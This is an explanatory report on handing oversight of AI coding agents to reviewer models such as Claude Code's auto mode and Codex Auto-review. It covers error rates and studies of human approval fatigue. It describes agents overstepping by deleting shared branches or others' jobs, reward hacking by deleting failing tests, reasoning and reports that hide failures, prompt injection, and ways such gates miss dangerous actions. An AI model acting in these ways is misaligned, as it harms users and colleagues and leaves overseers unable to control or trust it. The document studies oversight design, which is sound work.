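# Replacing human oversight of deployed AI agents with model-generated signals, and where this fails

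## What overseeing an AI agent involves and what a model can take over

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Each action it asks to carry out, such as running a command or sending a request, is a *tool call*. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define human oversight as the mechanisms people use to monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Laws such as the EU AI Act require human oversight for high-risk systems. In practice, most of the oversight falls to the user, who must give the agent its task and keep it from doing damage.

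Companies now hand part of the work of overseeing AI agents to other AI models. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Interactive terminal sessions now start this way by default, according to the *permission modes* page of the product's documentation.

### One coding session

Suppose a developer at an online shop opens a coding agent in the shop's code repository and types: "Checkout sometimes charges people twice. Fix that, and clean up the old branches." (A branch is a parallel line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on her own machine, others on a server she shares with colleagues.)

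Before typing anything, she could limit the agent with a file of standing instructions and a deny list of things it must never delete. Once the agent has read the code, it proposes a plan, which she can change or reject. Claude Code normally makes no edits until the user approves the plan, and the coding agent in xAI's *Plan Mode* works the same way. Then the agent edits files, runs the tests and asks to delete a dozen branches from the shared server, a tool call she can refuse. She can watch the log during the run and stop the agent at any time. When the agent reports that it has finished, she reads the changes line by line and either accepts them or sends them back with an explanation of what is wrong. Three days later, a colleague finds his unfinished work gone. Somebody now has to work out what happened from the *session record*, the log of the agent's run with its instructions, tool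 calls, results and (where available) reasoning.

Overseeing an AI agent involves six jobs: stating what is wanted, approving actions, watching the run, judging the result, correcting the agent, and investigating after harm. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, give a very similar list and point out that a person sees different information in each position. Someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later command, while someone who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

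People don't spread their effort evenly over the six jobs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits beforehand, planned together with the agent and reviewed its output afterwards. They rarely watched it run, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. The researchers guess that the developers had already cut the work into small pieces, so that each run was short and easy to check at the end. The sample is small and mostly from one company, but if the guess is right, the jobs are partly substitutes for one another, and anyone who automates one should check which others depend on it.

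### What stands in for the person

A *model-generated signal* is a verdict, score, critique or warning that a model produces and someone uses in place of a human judgment. A *reviewer model* is any model that produces such signals about an agent. The three kinds of reviewer model are approval gates, session monitors and judges, and together they can do some of the work in all six jobs.

One part of oversight is stating what is wanted. A model can draft the plan, or compare a plan with the request and criticise it, but it lacks whatever the user didn't think to write down. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues about asking an agent for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent wrote code that stops at T, but the program needed a new parameter for how long to stop. Experienced developers also have requirements for security, performance and maintainability that they seldom spell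 out. A model that checks the plan against the request will pass a plan that omits these requirements, because the request omitted them too. The agent can ask the user questions, but this only helps with gaps it has detected. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

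An *approval gate* is a reviewer model that takes over the job of approving actions, allowing or blocking a tool call before it runs. The knowledge it lacks is mostly about who owns what and how much damage a mistake would do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was told to "cancel my job". It searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user knew which job was hers, but the command didn't identify it, and the job the agent picked could have been someone else's. In another case from the same incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches and it set about deleting remote ones, when the user may have meant only the local copies. Engineers use the term *overeager action* for a step like these, which is meant to help with the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorized. A command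 may also not show how much damage a mistake would do. The same delete command is harmless on a test database but disastrous on the one that holds the shop's orders.

A model acting as a gate is at less of a disadvantage against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker tries to divert the agent from its user's task by planting instructions in material it reads. If the agent tries to send the contents of a password file to an unknown website, the model can detect that the user didn't ask for this without any private knowledge of her.

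A *session monitor* takes over the watching. It reads the session record during or after the run and flags problems, and often its material includes the agent's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. Unlike the developers in the interviews, it can read all of it. But many of the reasons for which people step in aren't in the record at all. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause, the largest group (32%) consisted of users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 5% had changed their requirements halfway through, and 7% had simply got enough help to carry on by themselves. A monitor could plausibly spot an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, which accounted for 17%. It can't read that the user has changed her mind. (Claude did the sorting, so these percentages are themselves model-generated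 signals.)

A *judge* is a reviewer model that takes over the job of grading finished work for quality or success. This is difficult because the right standard depends on what the work is for. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demo. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's knowledge of the code. The two could want opposite verdicts on the same program. Another difficulty is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. For example, an agent can pass a test suite by deleting a failing test.

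When the agent needs correcting, the signal is a critique or the reason for a refusal, which the agent receives as input for its next attempt. A model can produce these quickly and in any quantity. But the user knows which of several repairs she would accept, and whether the job is still worth doing. One developer in the interviews found that redirecting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, and began stopping it, rewriting the prompt and starting over instead.

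The remaining task is investigation, where a session monitor can go through stored records and propose a sequence of events. The harm usually shows up outside those records, in the colleague's lost work or the customer's bank statement, so people have to report it. The records can also be misleading. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning didn't reflect what drove their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures. Human and model investigators therefore need evidence that the agent didn't write. Zhu and Cai suggest database fields, transaction receipts and the recorded differences between versions of the code.

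### Where the practice came from

Models first took over human judgments in training and testing. Developers of chat assistants had relied on tens of thousands of human preference labels, each recording which of two answers a person preferred. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model made the comparisons for harmlessness instead, guided by roughly ten written principles, while people still supplied the labels for helpfulness. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested models as judges of chatbot answers and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases when the order of two similar answers was swapped. On a handful of mathematics questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of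 20 when it had a reference solution to compare. A bad verdict misplaced a chatbot in a ranking or added some noise to its training. Errors became more serious with agents, whose mistakes change real systems. Mitchell and colleagues list silently deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorized financial transactions.

### Three degrees of replacement

A reviewer model can *advise* a person, who still decides every case. It can also *decide and escalate*, settling most cases itself and passing the rest to a person, or it can *decide alone*.

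The degree depends on the deployment as much as on the model. Claude Code's approval gate hands control back to the user after it has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. When the same agent runs from a script with no approval channel, no user can take over, and the agent carries on without the blocked action, which moves the gate from the second degree to the third even though the model is the same.

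Whether the second degree is a safe compromise depends on which cases reach a person. A gate that escalates after repeated blocks passes on actions it has refused, so a harmful action that it wrongly allows never reaches a person by that route. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes three other triggers for human review. The application's specification can require review of certain actions in advance. An agent can request review when uncertain, but the orchestrator (the component that coordinates the agents) decides whether to involve a person. The orchestrator can also start a review itself when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. Of these three triggers, only the advance requirement works even if no software detects that the situation is unusual.

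These degrees are easy to confuse with levels of autonomy, which describe the agent and its user. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), such scales go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the approver level, the agent turns to the user when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. If a reviewer model answers those requests instead, the agent still asks as before, but the user becomes an observer for the actions the model settles. A company that puts its agent at the approver level should therefore also say who or what approves the requests.

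*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". That seems right for agents, but it doesn't settle when to give a reviewer more authority. An agent may have a clean record because it rarely tries anything harmful. Such a record contains almost no evidence about whether the reviewer would have stopped a harmful action, so the reviewer's error rates need to be measured separately.

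### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Imagine 100 tool calls, 10 of them bad, and an approval gate that rules on each one.

| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good actions | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- The *false-negative rate* is the share of bad cases that the reviewer lets through: 2 of 10, or 20%.
- *Recall* is one minus that rate, the share of bad cases it catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
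- The *false-positive rate* is the share of good cases that it wrongly flags or blocks: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are really bad: 8 of 17, or about 47%.
- The *base rate* is how common bad cases are among all cases reviewed: 10 of 100, or 10%.

Most confusion about these numbers comes from their denominators. The nine wrongly blocked actions are 10% of the good actions but 53% of the blocks, so a supplier can quote the first figure while the person who handles the blocks finds that more than half of them are wrong. Accuracy is misleading here because this gate gets 89 of 100 decisions right, while a gate that allowed everything would get 90 right without stopping a single bad action.

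Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the gate has the same recall and false-positive rate, but only 1 action in 100 is bad. Out of 1,000 actions, it catches 8 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly blocks 99 of the 990 good ones, so its precision is about 7%. A base rate this low is probably closer to ordinary use. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from its public programming interface were irreversible. Irreversible actions aren't necessarily bad, but the figure gives some idea of how rare consequential actions may be.

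Somebody also has to decide which ten actions belong in the top row. This is usually simple for a leaked password, but for the deleted branches it depends on what the developer meant by "old" and whose work was on them, so people who know both have to supply the answers. With those answers, the same table can also score a person who clicks through permission prompts.

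## How well people review agents now

A company should find out how well its staff review agents before replacing their review with a model's. A model can do better than someone who clicks "approve" without reading but worse than someone who reads. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode, the approval gate in Claude Code, is "arguably a regression" for a user who checks every action carefully. Anyone claiming that a model matches human review therefore needs to say which humans, and under what conditions.

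### Approval rates and skipped prompts

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't show that people approve prompts without reading them, though they may well do so. If 1 tool call in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of calls, which is more than Claude Code's users do. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, we need to know which of the approved actions were bad.

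Settings files show that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing any command. About 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off, so nobody approves individual commands in those sessions.

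Prompts can also fail people who do read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything, and a reviewer can't tell without opening it. In 80 (a few reports are in both groups), users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

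People check an agent's results more closely than they watch it work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7%. A model assigned the labels for corrections and rejections, and these early adopters may not be typical. Still, the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also reviewed output and rarely watched the run. Reviewing results afterwards is reasonable when mistakes can be undone, but it is too late to prevent irreversible ones, such as a leaked password.

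### The planted-command study

Anthropic tested attention directly. Through a research vendor it hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval never ran anything dangerous. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands. (It published the totals and the two kinds of disagreement; the other cells follow by subtraction.)

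| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The sampling error on the testers' figure is only about two percentage points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, so having one of them review the commands it allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

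Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is known as *approval fatigue*. Two months earlier, Turan (2026) had only simulated it, in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, and called for a human study. Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action when fresh. After a set number of reviews, its reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Under these assumptions, sending the reviewer every action lets more danger through than sending about two thirds of them.

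Anthropic's testers started below that floor, missing 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Most of their misses therefore had some cause other than a long session, and shorter sessions would have helped only a little. Part of the decline may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, they may have been careless from the start.

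It is hard to judge how far the 13.6% applies to working developers. Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that performed best in it. The testers had no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found through interviews and a survey that how software practitioners monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had, and how tired they were. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. When the danger depends on permission or ownership, developers can draw on knowledge of their own project that a paid tester doesn't have.

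Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe prompts, so readers can't tell how many of the 143 recognized the danger and how many just refuse prompts occasionally. The 5% refusal rate late in a session isn't far above the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject.

The 13.6% figure is an average over people. Perhaps everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or one person in seven reads every prompt and the others read none. In the second case, a company could catch many more dangerous commands without any model by assigning approvals to the people who read the prompts.

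### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level.

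These are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. As an invented example, suppose manual and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions containing six serious harms, and the pipeline finds every harm. If it flags 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, perhaps because an agent left alone for longer does more that looks suspicious, the harm rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes are equally dangerous. The real flagging rates could just as easily make auto mode look worse than it is, and without them the comparison doesn't give the risk per session.

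Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have contained different people doing different work. If the grader and the classifier miss the same kinds of harm, a harmful action that the classifier allows will also get a low harm score, making auto mode look safer than it is. People grading a sample without knowing the mode could have checked for this. The planted-command study is better evidence because the vendor knew which command was dangerous.

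### What independent studies found

Researchers who don't sell approval tools have found higher catch rates, though on different tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

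For another 44 participants, a model allowed eight of the required actions by itself and escalated the remaining ten actions, including all seven that overreached. Participants still approved the overreaching actions 46% of the time.

Several features made Yan's task easier than the testers'. There were only 18 prompts, and they described actions in plain language, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Some approvals were also hardly mistakes. Of those who decided on every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was away. Excluding the airport call, this group blocked 68% of the out-of-bounds actions.

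Checking finished code is slower, and people miss a lot there too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short Python tasks and a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a defect the supplied checks didn't reveal. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but often only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to look again. In five cases, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize it.

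The reviewers' confidence was no guide to whether they had missed a defect, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Skill made a difference, with self-described beginners resolving 16.7% of the defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, although these groups had only six and seven members. Resolution rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The choice of planted defects therefore strongly affects how good reviewers appear to be.

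Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is just a hint. If it holds, reviewers would probably miss more defects in ordinary use, where they mostly see the agent succeed.

Human review also seems to be getting thinner in real projects. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as output grew, and the rate was far lower still for accounts that run automated fleets of agents. This is a crude measure of review, since good code needs fewer comments.

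*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) compares agents with human reviewers more directly, using historical bugs that people had confirmed. The best review agent, running Claude Opus 5, caught 64.2% of the bugs that human review had missed and people found only after the code was merged. The same agent missed a fifth of the bugs that people had found before the merge, so using either kind of review alone would miss bugs that the other catches.

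### Measuring a baseline

People caught 13.6% of the planted commands, 39% of the hidden defects and, when they judged every action, 59.6% of the overreach in Yan's simulated day. The rate varies so much with the reviewer and the material that a company needs to measure its own. The online shop with the double charges could do so as follows.

1. Count what people review at all. The logs show how many tool calls ran without a prompt because of a standing rule or a disabled setting. If half of the dangerous commands would never raise a prompt and people catch 14% of the rest, they catch 7% overall.

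2. Write planted cases that can't do harm. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output. For a command, it's enough to change the text of the prompt and discard the action whatever the person answers. The shop might plant a deletion of the orders table, an upload of customer addresses to a public site, and the removal of a colleague's branch. Each case should fit what the agent was doing, or staff will learn to spot the odd one out. For finished code, plant a defect that passes the tests and take it out before release.

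3. Settle what to tell the staff. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, had a coding assistant feed 55 students an occasional wrong line, such as one that counted down where the program had to count up. The students didn't know, and an ethics board had approved the deception. At work, it seems fairer to announce that such checks happen, without saying when, and to keep the results out of performance reviews.

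4. Keep the planted cases rare, and record how often people refuse ordinary good actions. This gives a false-positive rate to set beside the catch rate. Log the time per decision too, because review time that drops while the approval rate stays constant suggests fading attention.

5. Draw the position of each planted prompt at random before the session starts, say the 5th, the 30th or the 60th. Compare early and late catches only among sessions that reached the 60th prompt, so that both groups contain the same sort of people.

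6. Report commands, plans and finished code separately. Among commands, keep obvious destruction apart from unclear permission. About 100 planted cases per category give a catch rate that is accurate to within ten percentage points, so a small company will have to make do with few categories.

7. Finish the first round before telling anyone how they did. The participants of Dissanayake and colleagues resolved 28% of hidden defects in their first round and 51% after seeing their results. Practice may explain some of the gain, but feedback is cheap, and the shop should know what it achieves before it pays for a model.

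8. Add a careful-expert condition. Give the same cases, mixed with good ones, to people who know the shop's systems. They should have short sessions, enough time, and access to the files and scripts that each command would touch. Where the experts disagree about a case even after discussing it, leave it out of the score.

The shop can then run the reviewer model on the same cases. If the staff catch 15% of the bad actions, the model 85% and the experts 95%, the model is a big improvement on the shop's current review but still lets through three times as many bad actions as the experts. The shop therefore has good reason to keep paying experts to review the few commands that can destroy the orders database. Anthropic similarly recommends that its customers review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

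## Letting a model approve actions before they run

Anthropic released auto mode, the approval gate in Claude Code, in March 2026 and made it the default on several plans in August. In April, OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. Both companies say they released these features because many users had switched the permission prompts off or approved them without thinking, so the alternative to a model's review was often no review.

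### Which actions auto mode checks

In the online shop example, an agent is fixing the double charges and clearing out old branches. Most of its actions never reach the *classifier*, the model that serves as Claude Code's gate. Reading and searching the checkout code can't change anything, so a fixed list lets those calls through. Edits to files inside the project also pass, except for sensitive files such as git's own settings, because the developer can inspect and undo them with version control. The classifier handles most of the rest: shell commands, web requests, external tools, file changes elsewhere on the machine, and the starting of *subagents*, other agents that do part of the first agent's work.

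In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the developer's very broad permission rules, such as those for Python, because they would let almost any command skip the classifier. It restores them when auto mode ends. Narrow rules, such as one that allows `npm test`, stay in force. Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerously broad rules will never be complete.

The classifier is a general-purpose language model with long written instructions. It has to judge what an action would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents, and it should treat a chain of joined commands as one action. It also has to decide what the user authorized. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a question like "can we fix this?" doesn't count as an instruction.

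Each company can adapt these instructions by setting which systems to trust, what to block and what to exempt. At launch, the default was to trust only the current repository. More than twenty block rules covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code, and skipping safeguards on shared systems.

An instruction to "clean up the old branches" doesn't authorize a mass deletion on the shared server, so the classifier should block the deletion. The developer can then allow it in the conversation, but she has to be specific. In Anthropic's example, "you can force-push" (overwrite the history on the server) isn't enough, because the user also has to name the branch. The developer's approval covers one action unless she says it also applies to later ones. Approval in the conversation isn't supposed to work for sending code or secrets to outsiders. To do that, she would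 have to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

### Two-stage filtering

Reasoning carefully about every command would be slow and expensive, so auto mode reviews actions in two stages. In the first, the classifier answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. The action runs unless the classifier flags it, in which case the classifier receives the same material again with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. The second verdict is final. The second call can reuse most of the computation from the first because the two inputs are almost identical.

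Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for the two together:

| Test cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False-negative rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | False-negative rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms. If almost all of the 10,000 real calls were harmless, the first stage flagged about 850 of them and the second released roughly 810. But the gate stops an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can't catch a dangerous action that the first missed, and it adds a miss whenever it releases one that the first flagged. Of the 1,000 data leaks, the first stage missed 18 and the second released another 39. On both sets of dangerous actions, the second stage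 accounts for more than half of the misses, even though it is slower and meant to be more careful.

Anthropic found that when the classifier missed overeager actions, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A company that fears misses more than interruptions could therefore have a person decide whenever the two stages disagree. At Anthropic's rates, that person would have to review about eight of every 100 harmless calls. That's too many for ordinary coding, but the shop might accept it for commands that touch the orders database.

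The 17% figure is nine misses out of 52, a sample so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% can't be a simple count out of 52, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Perhaps Anthropic averaged several runs.

The 52 cases also don't include overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic then used the same cases to tune the first stage and to compare different inputs for the classifier. Results on cases that guided the design tend to be better than results on new ones.

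The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of calls in a session. A gate that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls has about a 10% chance of blocking at least one in a session of 26. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto contained a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful without holding up legitimate tasks. But if Gusto's sessions typically contain a few dozen calls, false alarms alone could produce the whole figure. Checking this would require reviewing the denied actions.

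### What the classifier doesn't read

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations and the results of those calls.

An agent about to delete a branch might write that the user implicitly approved this earlier, or that the branch is definitely its own. If the classifier read this justification, it might approve the deletion. An overeager agent can produce such a justification during ordinary problem-solving, without any intent to deceive.

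Tool results are dangerous because they include web pages and files, where an attacker can plant instructions. The classifier rarely needs to read tool results. For example, it can recognize a request to send passwords to a stranger without reading the file that prompted it.

The classifier can't tell where the agent got its information, because it doesn't see the agent's messages or the tool results. If the agent cancels a job called abc123, the name may have come from a list of the user's jobs, or the agent may have invented it. When Anthropic added the messages and results on its overeager cases, the classifier performed worse, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested.

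Later versions give the classifier some of the missing context without relying on the agent's account. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether any exists. For a push, it now also tells the classifier whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because a push that is routine for one destination can be a leak for another. This seems like a good way to inform the classifier, since a malicious web page has little influence over what git reports. The classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, which is riskier because anyone who can edit the file can add to the classifier's input.

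The agent still has to read tool results, so a separate detector, which Anthropic calls a *probe*, scans them first and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. An attack works only if the agent follows the planted instructions, with no warning from the probe or in spite of one, and the classifier accepts the resulting tool call as something the user wanted.

Subagents need extra checks because their instructions come from another agent. Suppose the shop's main agent tells a subagent to delete every remote branch older than a month. In the subagent's session record, that instruction appears where the user's request would normally be, so the deletion looks fully authorized. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the task with the developer's vaguer request. Each of the subagent's actions then goes through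 the usual gate. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work again, in case something the subagent read diverted it from its task. If this review flags a problem, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the block. In most sessions, the reason is only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once, so a long task can continue despite several false alarms.

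Vorwerck recounts that before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had begun building a gate in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person on Slack. Auto mode instead sends doubtful cases back to the agent, and a person takes over only after repeated blocks.

When a script ran without a user present, Claude Code originally ended the process after repeated blocks. Anthropic now lets the agent continue, so it can keep trying variations. If each of five attempts at a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, there would be a 61% chance that at least one succeeded. Real attempts resemble one another, so the classifier would probably judge them alike, which would make the true figure lower. A company that runs agents overnight should still set its own limit on repeated blocks.

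A gate can also fail to return a verdict, for example because the connection drops or the reply is unreadable. Auto mode then denies the action, and after ten responses in a row without a verdict it can stop the agent's turn. Some commands are too destructive to leave to the classifier. If Claude Code recognizes that a command from the agent would delete the user's home directory, it asks the user in the terminal and denies the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

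### How Codex Auto-review works

Codex runs the agent in a *sandbox*, a technical boundary around what the agent can reach. In the standard setup, the agent can read files, edit those in an approved folder, and run local commands without network access, all without review. To do anything more, such as download a package or change a file elsewhere, it must request approval. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent instead of the user. At release, the second agent ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting.

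Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run without review.
- 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7.
- After 4 of the 7 denials, the agent continues by a safer route. After the other 3, it stops and asks the user.

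With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3, which is the basis for OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops. These figures depend heavily on the sandbox. If the approved folder is too small or the network rules are too strict, many more harmless requests will need review.

The illustration is about convenience and omits how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful and how many of the 7 denials were mistakes. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on real requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this test. Users approve almost everything, and if one had approved a dangerous command, correctly denying it would have lowered the reviewer's score.

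Trębacz and colleagues measured safety mostly on synthetic cases, because dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. They report 99.3% recall on prompt injections that involve running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but recall falls to 90.2% when they add destructive deletions and data tampering.

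They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may be true, but if so, the cases should have been relabeled and the score recalculated. Until someone publishes a new score, a company worried about deleted data should use the lower figure.

In a third result, the reviewer caught 96.1% of agent runs on the hard portion of a test called MonitoringBench. A run counts as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. This is more lenient than judging each action, because a long run gives the reviewer many chances to reject something, and even mistakenly rejecting a harmless step counts as a catch.

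OpenAI's 90.3% on overeager actions and Anthropic's 83% don't show which gate is better, because Anthropic used real actions and OpenAI used synthetic ones. The confidence interval for Anthropic's figure also runs from about 70% to 91%, which includes OpenAI's result, and OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases behind its figure.

### Where the designs differ

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
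| What it checks | Calls that no permission rule or exemption settles, including most shell commands | Requests to leave the sandbox, and other calls that need approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, tool calls, standing instructions, some facts from git | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| After a denial | The agent gets the reason and looks for another route | The agent gets the reason and looks for a safer route, or asks the user |
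| After repeated denials | Prompts the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total; scripts carry on | Stops the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| If no verdict arrives | Denies the action | Reports a timeout separately from a denial |

Auto-review depends on the quality of the sandbox. The reviewer never receives commands that can do harm inside the approved folder, such as one that deletes unsaved work. Auto mode reviews shell commands even where there is no sandbox, so the model has to make more of the decisions. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, which users can combine with auto mode.

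The companies made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a page of the Codex documentation, the reviewer reads the agent's visible updates and the results of its tool calls, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, so it could check whether job abc123 belongs to the user. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written. In some cases, OpenAI's own testers misled it into approving commands, and the company was working on fixes when it published the results. Anthropic's experiment supports withholding the material, but it used Anthropic's classifier and a small set of overeager cases. A different model might make better use of the extra context.

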